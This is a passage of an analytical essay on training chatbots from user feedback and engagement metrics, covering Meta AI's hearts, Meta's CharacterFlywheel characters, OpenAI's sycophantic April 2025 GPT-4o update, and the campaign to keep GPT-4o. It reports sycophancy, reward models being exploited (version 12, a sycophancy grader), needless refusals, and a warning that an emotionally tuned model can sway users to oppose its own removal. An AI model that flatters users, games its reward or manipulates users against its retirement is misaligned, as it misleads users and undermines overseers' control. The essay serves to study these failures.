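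Using hearts to train only a chatbot's tone could still make it less accurate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained five models, including versions of GPT and Llama, to sound warmer. The instructions for making answers warmer, printed in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), required every factual detail to stay the same. The warmer models still made more errors and were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false belief. The effect was strongest when the user expressed sadness. When the researchers made models colder instead, accuracy held steady or improved.

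The Oxford researchers did not train on hearts, and Meta's helpfulness score may have limited any such damage. But hearts increased most in emotional conversations, where the Oxford experiment found the greatest harm. Han and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy for their three versions, so the effect on Meta AI's accuracy is unknown.

### Users or annotators

Han and colleagues object to relying on annotators, who follow researchers' guidelines, mainly because of scale. They argue that once a chatbot has a very large number of users, annotators can't represent those users' varied goals and values, so a company should learn from the users themselves.

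The experiment supports part of this. The baseline had already learned from annotators' judgements, but training on hearts still changed its manner in a way that drew more positive reactions. Annotators apparently valued warmth less than the users who give hearts do.

Meta's experiment doesn't show that users are better judges than annotators. Meta did not ask annotators to compare the three versions or ask users which one they preferred overall. The heart-trained versions also depended on annotators, whose ratings produced the helpfulness and safety scores that kept the chatbot useful. The 1,000 hearts in the baseline group came from at most 1,000 people. Han and colleagues don't describe these people, so the users whose taste shaped the chatbot may have been an unusual minority.

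### Do hearts stand for satisfaction?

Han and colleagues call hearts a proxy for satisfaction and do not claim to optimise satisfaction directly. They justify the proxy by its link with retention, but that link is only a correlation. A user who already likes Meta AI may both give more hearts and come back more often. Training the chatbot to get more hearts from other users wouldn't necessarily bring them back.

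Even if hearts did cause people to return, the trial's gain would have little effect on retention. The odds ratio of 1.08 is for a rise of 10 percentage points in hearts, whereas the aggressive version raised hearts by 0.028 points. At that rate, the odds of returning would increase by about 0.02%. If 30% of users normally came back, roughly five more in every 100,000 would do so. The retention data may show that hearts come from contented users, but they are little reason for Meta to expect that more hearts will keep people using the product.

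The trial could have tested retention directly by counting how many users of each version came back, but Han and colleagues report only the hearts and leave retention and trust for future work. A warmer tone might affect retention in ways that hearts don't capture, and the early goodbyes might drive people away, so the true effect could be larger than this calculation suggests or in the opposite direction.

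A rise in retention would not prove that users were better off, either. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, using Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, including agreement, complaints, new insights and returning on later days. They then used different mixes of these predictions to choose Ash's replies in conversations with simulated users.

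Choosing replies only for user agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted retention that came from using a broad mix of 26 signals. But when replies were chosen for agreement and other signs of approval, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to users revealing less, not to their feeling better. The broad mix increased appreciation and positive feelings without a significant change in distress.

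Simulated users may not behave like real ones, although the retention model's predictions had matched most of the clear results from earlier live tests. Zhu and colleagues also defend retention as one goal among several, because people can't benefit from a mental health chatbot they have stopped using. Ash's more engaged users tend to show greater improvement in symptoms of depression, but this is again a correlation, reported by a company that gains when users return.

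## Meta's character chatbots: fifteen versions tuned for engagement

Meta's engineers optimized the chatbots in another product, AI Studio, for how much people used them. AI Studio let people build chatbots with a name, a personality and a set of instructions, and share them on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. The examples in its July 2024 announcement included a guide to local dining customs and a talking stress ball for bad days at work (Meta, 2024). Nover's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* describes such characters as part of a wider plan to make Meta's platforms "more entertaining and engaging".

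*CharacterFlywheel* describes fifteen versions of the language model behind these characters. Meta developed seven before the launch and released eight more by the spring of 2025. In August 2026, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, though existing ones remain active.

### One cycle

Engineers can't train a model directly on whether people come back, because training requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the score, and no formula connects the parameters to whether someone opens Instagram again. Meta therefore trained the chatbot on scores from reward models and checked the result against users' real behaviour at the end of each cycle.

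Each cycle starts with conversations from the version currently in use. Software removes private or unsafe material and near-duplicates, then adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the samples come from the first turn of a conversation and no more than 3% come from any one character. Without the 3% cap, a few popular characters could influence the style of all the others.

Annotators then read the character's description, the conversation and two possible answers, and pick the more engaging one. Some chat with the character themselves instead of reading someone else's conversation. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers. Meta filters out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model can't simply learn to score those features.

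These comparisons train Bradley–Terry reward models. Other models, mostly smaller, learn to predict what users do, such as tapping a thumbs-up. The chatbot starts as Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trains it to imitate high-scoring answers, makes small fixes with DPO and then applies reinforcement learning. Finally, Meta gives the new version to a random group of users, typically 10% of traffic, and compares them for seven days with an equally large group using the current version.

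### Breadth and depth

Meta judged each test by engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of days in the week on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is a user's total activity over the week, averaged only over users who were active at all. Activity apparently means the number of messages sent, since an appendix refers to "total sends".

In a hypothetical group of three, Ana chats on six days of a week and sends 30 messages, Ben sends 300 on a single day, and Carl never opens the app. Breadth is 33%, the average of six sevenths, one seventh and zero. Depth is 165 messages, the average for Ana and Ben. Ben sends 91% of the messages, but Ana accounts for six of the group's seven active days. A company that maximises depth therefore mostly learns what its heaviest users like. Breadth counts users more equally, because each person can add at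 most seven days.

Depth can also rise because casual users leave. If Ana left, depth would rise to 300 even though the product had lost half its active users. That loss would be visible in breadth, which would fall to 5%, so the two numbers need to be read together.

Measures of engagement can also conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) looked at users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer of them, and the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. This correlation doesn't prove that long conversations discourage people from returning.

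### Eight releases

The table shows the change in breadth and depth for each version released after the launch. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero. The last two columns show each version's win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model scored its answer above the previous version's. One reward model was trained on conversations from the public and the other on conversations from internal testing.

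| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user-traffic reward model | Win rate, internal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
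| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The introduction to *CharacterFlywheel* claims that seven improved both measures, but only six did, because version 8 did not raise breadth and version 12 did not raise depth. Only four of those six had intervals entirely above zero for both measures.

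These margins of error are more reliable than those in Meta's trial of hearts, because the engineers calculated them from each user's weekly total instead of treating every message as independent.

If all the changes lasted and compounded, version 15 would have about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth than version 7. A seven-day test can't show whether they lasted, because people may just be curious about a chatbot that behaves differently. Total engagement did grow over the period, but Meta doesn't attribute all the growth to the models.

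Some of the gains had little to do with feedback. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and Meta credits this feature with a 1.7% rise in breadth, nearly all of that version's gain. In version 10 the characters began sending pictures without being asked, and breadth rose another 2.1%, though Meta made other improvements at the same time.

### Version 12

Version 12 was the best release yet according to the user-traffic reward model, beating its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons. Under the internal reward model, it won only 43.7%. Engagement breadth among public users stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9% (interval −5.6% to −0.2%), which was consistent with the internal model's result.

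Meta attributes this to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of answers that the reward model scored unreliably, so the scores rose while the conversations got no more engaging. Meta's reward models did go out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to mid-November 2024 agreed with annotators on only 54.6% of the live-chat pairs in the next batch, where guessing would give 50%. Its successor, which had that batch in its training data, reached 66.9%.

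The engineers also blame version 12's heavy use of emojis. Their table makes this doubtful, because it shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's answers, a lower share than in any version before the launch.

Afterwards Meta decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. A chatbot that suddenly wins far more often may be exploiting a weakness in the scoring rather than giving better answers. Smaller steps keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, and the next cycle adds new comparisons before the chatbot changes further.

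The ceiling is a sensible precaution, but there is little evidence for 65% in particular. Meta states that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, yet version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% with the user-traffic model and the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded 65% and did very well. A strict 65% limit would have blocked these two releases, which were among the best, along with version 12, the one failure. Another passage of *CharacterFlywheel* puts the limit at 70%, which does separate version 12 from the rest, but it is easy to find such a limit once the results are known.

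A large gap between the two reward models' win rates looks like a better warning sign. The gap was 27 points in version 12 and no more than 11 in any other release. Meta now watches for this as well. But only one of the eight releases failed, which is too few failures to show how reliable either rule is.

### Four biases in users' reactions

Both of those reward models learned from annotators. Meta also tried to predict five user reactions: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-ups mostly favored the same versions as the annotator-trained reward model. But the engineers concluded that these signals should not be a direct target for reinforcement learning, because they had four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

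People often rate only the final answer in a conversation. Suppose a woman asks a cooking character what to make for dinner. It asks whether she eats meat, she says no, and it gives her a lentil recipe. She gives the recipe a thumbs-up but doesn't rate the question that made it suitable. From many such cases, the reward model learns to score long, concrete answers above clarifying questions, and a chatbot trained on it would suggest beef stew to the woman without asking whether she eats meat.

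Users also tend to give a thumbs-up to closing pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night", just as Meta AI's users gave hearts to farewells. The engineers compare the effect to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Training on continuation has the opposite problem. A farewell usually ends the chat, so a chatbot trained only to keep people writing might learn never to say good night, even when the user needs to sleep.

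The share of positive reactions varies with the activity, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. If both activities received equal numbers of ratings, with 90% positive for role-play and 60% for images, a reward model that recognised only the activity would still score a liked answer above a disliked one 70% of the time (counting ties as half).

The reaction may also be to something earlier in the chat. Suppose a man has repeatedly praised a character's detective story over twenty minutes, and the next instalment mistakenly brings the murdered butler back alive. The reward model still predicts a thumbs-up because it gives too much weight to the man's earlier praise and too little to the response it is scoring.

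Earlier turns in a conversation can teach a chatbot an unwanted habit even when the scoring does not reward it. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The chatbot had picked up the habit from the conversations in its training prompts, so Meta cleaned those prompts too.

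### Why Meta used the signals only to select examples

Meta kept the predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up, but reduced their role. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, and Meta uses the scores to help choose which one the chatbot should learn to imitate. The best answer enters the training data only if its score is above a threshold.

Selection limits the damage a flawed score can do because it only chooses among answers a model has already written. If none of them is a needless farewell, the selected answer won't be one. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers after every update, so a small preference for farewells can compound over thousands of rounds.

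Meta kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward because it could control their quality and composition, whereas user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Annotators' judgments are noisy too. In one test, three annotators judged every pair, and training barely improved a reward model's agreement with a single annotator picked at random, from 59% to 60% at best. Its agreement with unanimous verdicts rose from 67% to 71%. Random disagreement averages out over many examples, but the four biases in user reactions don't because they skew the data in the same direction every time.

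Selecting among a chatbot's answers can still have large effects on engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a reward model built from user behaviour on Chai, a social chatbot platform. The model was used only to reject low-scoring answers before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Chai's chatbot was far weaker than Meta's, so it had more room for improvement.

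Meta was still aiming for engagement when it relied on annotators. It asked them which answer was more engaging, so using their judgements avoided the quirks of thumbs-up ratings but didn't test whether engagement was a good goal.

### Was more engagement good for users?

*CharacterFlywheel* describes the product as serving entertainment, social connections and well-being, but none of its published measures covers users' well-being. The closest is "positive sentiment", which rose from 47% of answers in version 1 to 63% in version 8. It measures the chatbot's tone, which may be cheerful even when the user is miserable.

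Higher engagement may partly reflect a better product. The share of test answers that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Needless refusals in users' conversations fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, according to the results table, though the text gives lower figures for both. Users who return because a character has stopped refusing harmless requests have probably benefited.

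Company from a chatbot can also help people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, at least temporarily, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did. In a six-week study, students given a companion designed for wellness had better well-being at the end than students without it. But in another experiment, daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot.

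Evidence over longer periods is less encouraging. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app much like AI Studio, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This indirect effect was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations less well-being for each standard deviation more engagement.

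The chatbot may not have caused this association. Zhang and colleagues measured later engagement, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so loneliness could have driven people to the app. Engagement at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey, and the researchers tried to correct for these losses but acknowledge that bias may remain.

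The purpose of the chats probably matters more than their number. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which also studied Character.AI, found that heavier overall use was associated with higher well-being, but people who used the chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively. Measured by depth, a student who sends 200 messages while inventing a fantasy world counts the same as one who sends 200 because he has stopped seeing his friends.

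Extreme cases make it clearer why continuing a chat is poor evidence of benefit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it otherwise did. The sample isn't representative, and people who were already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to express such interest. But in these logs, a model that predicted continuation would have given high scores to messages that accompanied serious harm.

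Because Meta already assigned users to versions at random, it could have left one group on an old version for a year and surveyed both groups about loneliness, sleep and time with friends. The survey would need to be large, but Meta is one of the few organisations with millions of users to ask. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 people in each group, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, and a new version might well make a smaller difference.

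### What the safeguards cover

Meta took its safety standards for the characters from Llama 3.1. Automatic classifiers check each character when someone creates or changes it, and the system rejects any that fails a required rule. Staff review uncertain cases and characters that users report. During a chat, the system blocks prompts and answers that it classifies as unsafe. Meta releases a new version only after it passes automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Filters remove identifying details from conversations before annotators or training systems receive them.

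Each of these checks applies to a particular character, message or model, so none of them, as described, would detect a user who chats until four every morning with a character that never breaks a rule. Zhang and colleagues argue that with companion chatbots in general, a pattern of use can be harmful even if each exchange is harmless. *CharacterFlywheel* also gives no rate of safety violations for any version, so outsiders can't check whether violations rose as engagement did. It does count "instruction violations", but these are lapses from a character's role.

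Classifiers also enforce only the rules a company has written. According to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors following reports of problematic chats*, an internal document that surfaced in the summer of 2025 showed that Meta's guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. A filter that followed those guidelines would have let such conversations through. Meta then barred its chatbots from discussing sensitive topics with teenagers, and later announced that it would suspend their access to AI characters until it had a revised version. The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* notes that the announcement came the week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children from its apps. The suspension also covers people who say they are adults but whom Meta's software classifies as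 teenagers.

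## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

Meta decided not to use thumbs-ups as a direct training target for its characters. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-ups to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much. Less than four months later, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users campaigned to get it back, many of them because they missed its warmth.

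### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o now had a better personality. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, highlighted a Reddit user's report that it had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

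According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For example, if a man wrote late at night that he was about to resign by insulting his boss, such a model might praise his courage instead of giving him a reason to wait until morning.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. This takes effect quickly because it requires no training, but it alters a model's behaviour less than training does. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

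### The suspected cause

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, improvements to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had already been using such ratings to shape its models, so it was apparently this particular reward that was new.

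OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, as experiments have also found, and that the ratings therefore "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't explain in either post what the primary signal measured or how much weight each reward had.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The example of the business plan with the forgotten rent shows how a combination can still go wrong. With that example's invented scores, the flattering answer overtakes the plain one once predicted user reaction has a weight of 0.175. If two changes each had the same effect as adding 0.1 to that weight, either alone would leave the plain answer ahead by 0.85 to 0.82, and an engineer testing them one at a time would approve both. Together they would bring the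 weight to 0.2, and the flattering answer would win by 0.88 to 0.87.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no experiment that isolated the cause. Such an experiment could have compared otherwise identical models trained with and without the new reward, as Meta did with hearts. ChatGPT's memory feature might also have contributed. OpenAI found that it made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

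Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later gave a firmer account in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that teams examining the update traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. That is probably the best single explanation, but it comes from the same internal investigation, and outsiders can't check it.

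### Why OpenAI released it

Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking.

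OpenAI sided with the users in the test over its own expert testers, a decision it has since described as wrong.

User ratings helped train the model, and OpenAI then relied partly on ratings and usage when it decided to release the update. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both depended on users' approval. If people tend to like unearned praise, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the result looks like an improvement in a test that counts ratings. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

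OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The update mostly did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which covered personality as well as skills such as maths and coding. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, whereas the people at risk from flattery were ordinary users asking for advice.

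OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. If the employees are right, better tests would have solved only part of the problem, because some people at OpenAI had already recognised the fault and the company released the model anyway.

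It is also odd that the public objected to a model that test users had liked. OpenAI first blamed too much short-term feedback, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since the complaints also came quickly, within two days. One possible reason is that people in an A/B test see only their own conversations. A woman who reads that her novel is brilliant may believe it. Once everyone has the same model and people share its answers online, she can see that a user who jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal was also told the idea had "potential". ChatGPT's rating buttons don't capture what people learn by comparing their answers with other users'. Another possibility is that the people who complained had different tastes from the test users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and nobody has published a survey of how everyone else felt.

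### The version that came back

The rollback restored a version from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced behavior", but Altman wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

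If the current version already flatters people, a slightly more flattering successor may look like a small change in an A/B test, and several such changes can make a model much more flattering without any one of them causing alarm. Also testing each candidate against a fixed standard would show the cumulative change.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people were hospitalised and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened without a chatbot, or how much of the harm came from sycophancy. The April update cannot explain all of them, because it was fully available for only a few days.

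OpenAI also had evidence that frequent use doesn't reliably mean people are benefiting. In a month-long study it had run with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappiness may have led to the heavy use, as with Character.AI. Still, one of the measures on which HH had won was whether users came back each day.

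### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some models early. It said it would treat faults in behaviour, including personality, as grounds to block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, offer a choice of personalities and explore "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. When it collected user feedback, it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain in either post how it would measure that.

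The clearest drop in sycophancy came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company graded answers for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

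These A/B tests measured sycophancy directly, which the April tests had not done. The scores fell by nearly two thirds, but OpenAI doesn't explain their scale, so readers can't tell how often GPT-5 still flattered people. Training on a sycophancy grade can also lead to reward hacking. If the grader detects lavish compliments but misses quiet agreement with a false claim, training will mostly remove the compliments.

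OpenAI still used user behaviour in training. GPT-5 included a router, software that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. OpenAI trains the router partly on which answers users prefer and when they switch models, alongside measured correctness.

On 3 October OpenAI updated the default model again. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* says that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. The following year OpenAI also tried to reduce "teaser-style" phrasing in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, a term used in TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*.

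In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite conflicting evidence about its safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users held long conversations with the model that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult. In the self-harm conversations, 9.9% of the new model's messages violated OpenAI's safety policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. Online experiments, however, found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI promised to investigate the discrepancy.

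As in April 2025, encouraging results from live use outweighed a warning from another source. But this time OpenAI checked live answers for harm rather than relying on whether users liked them. The decision is hard to judge from outside because OpenAI doesn't say how large the online experiments were, and a small experiment could easily miss a rise in rare failures. In 2025, OpenAI promised that a bad proxy measurement could block a launch despite good A/B results, but it didn't say how bad the measurement would have to be. The contents page of the 2026 document lists no separate evaluation of sycophancy, though the company may run one internally.

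The same document describes a safer way to use feedback. OpenAI built a test from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and a grading model with web access checked the new models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than an earlier default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. Users' complaints determined only which questions to test, so a user who wrongly objected to a true statement couldn't train the model to deny it.

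### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o for most users at once. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), an independent study of the protest that followed, calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Altman replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". GPT-4o returned for paying subscribers only (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would watch how many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it. From then on, choosing GPT-4o from a menu was implicit feedback that could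 affect how long it remained available.

On 10 August, Altman wrote publicly that a small percentage of users could not keep a clear line between reality and fiction, and that ChatGPT should not reinforce delusions. OpenAI nevertheless made GPT-5 warmer soon afterwards, adding phrases such as "Good question". OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* notes that the company did not explain how such praise differs from sycophancy.

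In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Some subscribers who had regained GPT-4o now lost it in the conversations where they valued it most.

OpenAI says that it listened to people who wanted a friendlier chatbot, but doing so also suited its plans for growth. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

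On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and because they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). It said their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a friendly style or adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to the company.

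The protesters did not consider the new models equivalent to GPT-4o, and some tried to build their own version of it through OpenAI's API, where it was still available. But Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that corresponded to the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed copy still available dated from November 2024, before the updates of spring 2025. OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-5.1 too, which it had designed partly to meet the protesters' wishes. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, published by OpenAI, gives 11 March 2026 as the date it left ChatGPT.

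### What the protesters said

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One user who had named the chatbot wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that GPT-4o had been a partner in a creative business and that losing it without notice was a serious blow.

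Many users objected to having no choice. Lai found that 52% of posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such words, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The finding still suggests that a warning and a temporary option to keep the old model might have prevented some of the anger, even among people who disliked GPT-5.

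Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
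| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11% |

A post could count under two reasons. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far published reliability checks only for the reasons, using 200 posts. The checks compared one human researcher's labels with the majority label from five models. Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for these six categories. The broad pattern is probably sound, but differences of a few points between categories mean little.

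Wu also classified what the posts demanded. Among those with a clear demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted it to keep or restore GPT-4o. About 1% sought compensation or other redress. The campaign had become an improvised way to challenge OpenAI's decisions, and in August 2025 it got the company to reply and make a change.

Neither study shows what ChatGPT's users as a whole wanted. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged nearly ten posts each. People who didn't mind losing GPT-4o had little reason to use the hashtag.

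### How many people is 0.1%?

Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, who numbered about 800 million in late 2025, the figure would be 800,000. Both figures far exceed the number of accounts in Wu's study, so most people who still chose GPT-4o probably never joined the campaign on X.

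The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because the total includes free users, who had no access to the model. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o themselves, and people with no strong opinion stayed with the default. OpenAI could have published a better measure of demand, the share of eligible subscribers who used GPT-4o at least once a month.

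Even so, the great majority of subscribers had evidently moved on or never gone back, and the protesters would be a minority even with the correct denominator. But a small group can still be important. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it treated those groups as a reason for substantial safety work.

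### What a company should infer from a small group

The case for listening to the campaign is that people who have built a business or a daily routine around GPT-4o may lose a great deal if it is removed, while people who mildly prefer GPT-5.2 lose almost nothing if GPT-4o stays in a menu. Counting users ignores that difference. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suggested that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also thought that some users could grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

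But keeping an old model takes work, and OpenAI said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use. A more troubling objection is that users may prefer GPT-4o so strongly because of the fault OpenAI was trying to correct. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. On this view, intense loyalty to a flattering chatbot is a reason for concern, and a company that rewards such loyalty will build more chatbots that inspire it. Keeping GPT-4o as an option would not protect the people most at risk, since they would be the most likely to choose it.

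That objection is too broad if it dismisses everyone who protested. Some needed GPT-4o for work, and others may have valued its warmth without being harmed. In Wu's study, about 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to people calling GPT-4o's users addicted or delusional, or dismissing their posts as fake. An adult's attachment to a product isn't enough to show that she can no longer judge it, but her sincerity doesn't show that the product is good for her.

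The April complaints also came from a vocal group and contradicted the A/B results, but OpenAI was right to act on them. Whether the complaints were true mattered more than how many people made them, and anyone could read the answers and see that ChatGPT was praising terrible ideas.

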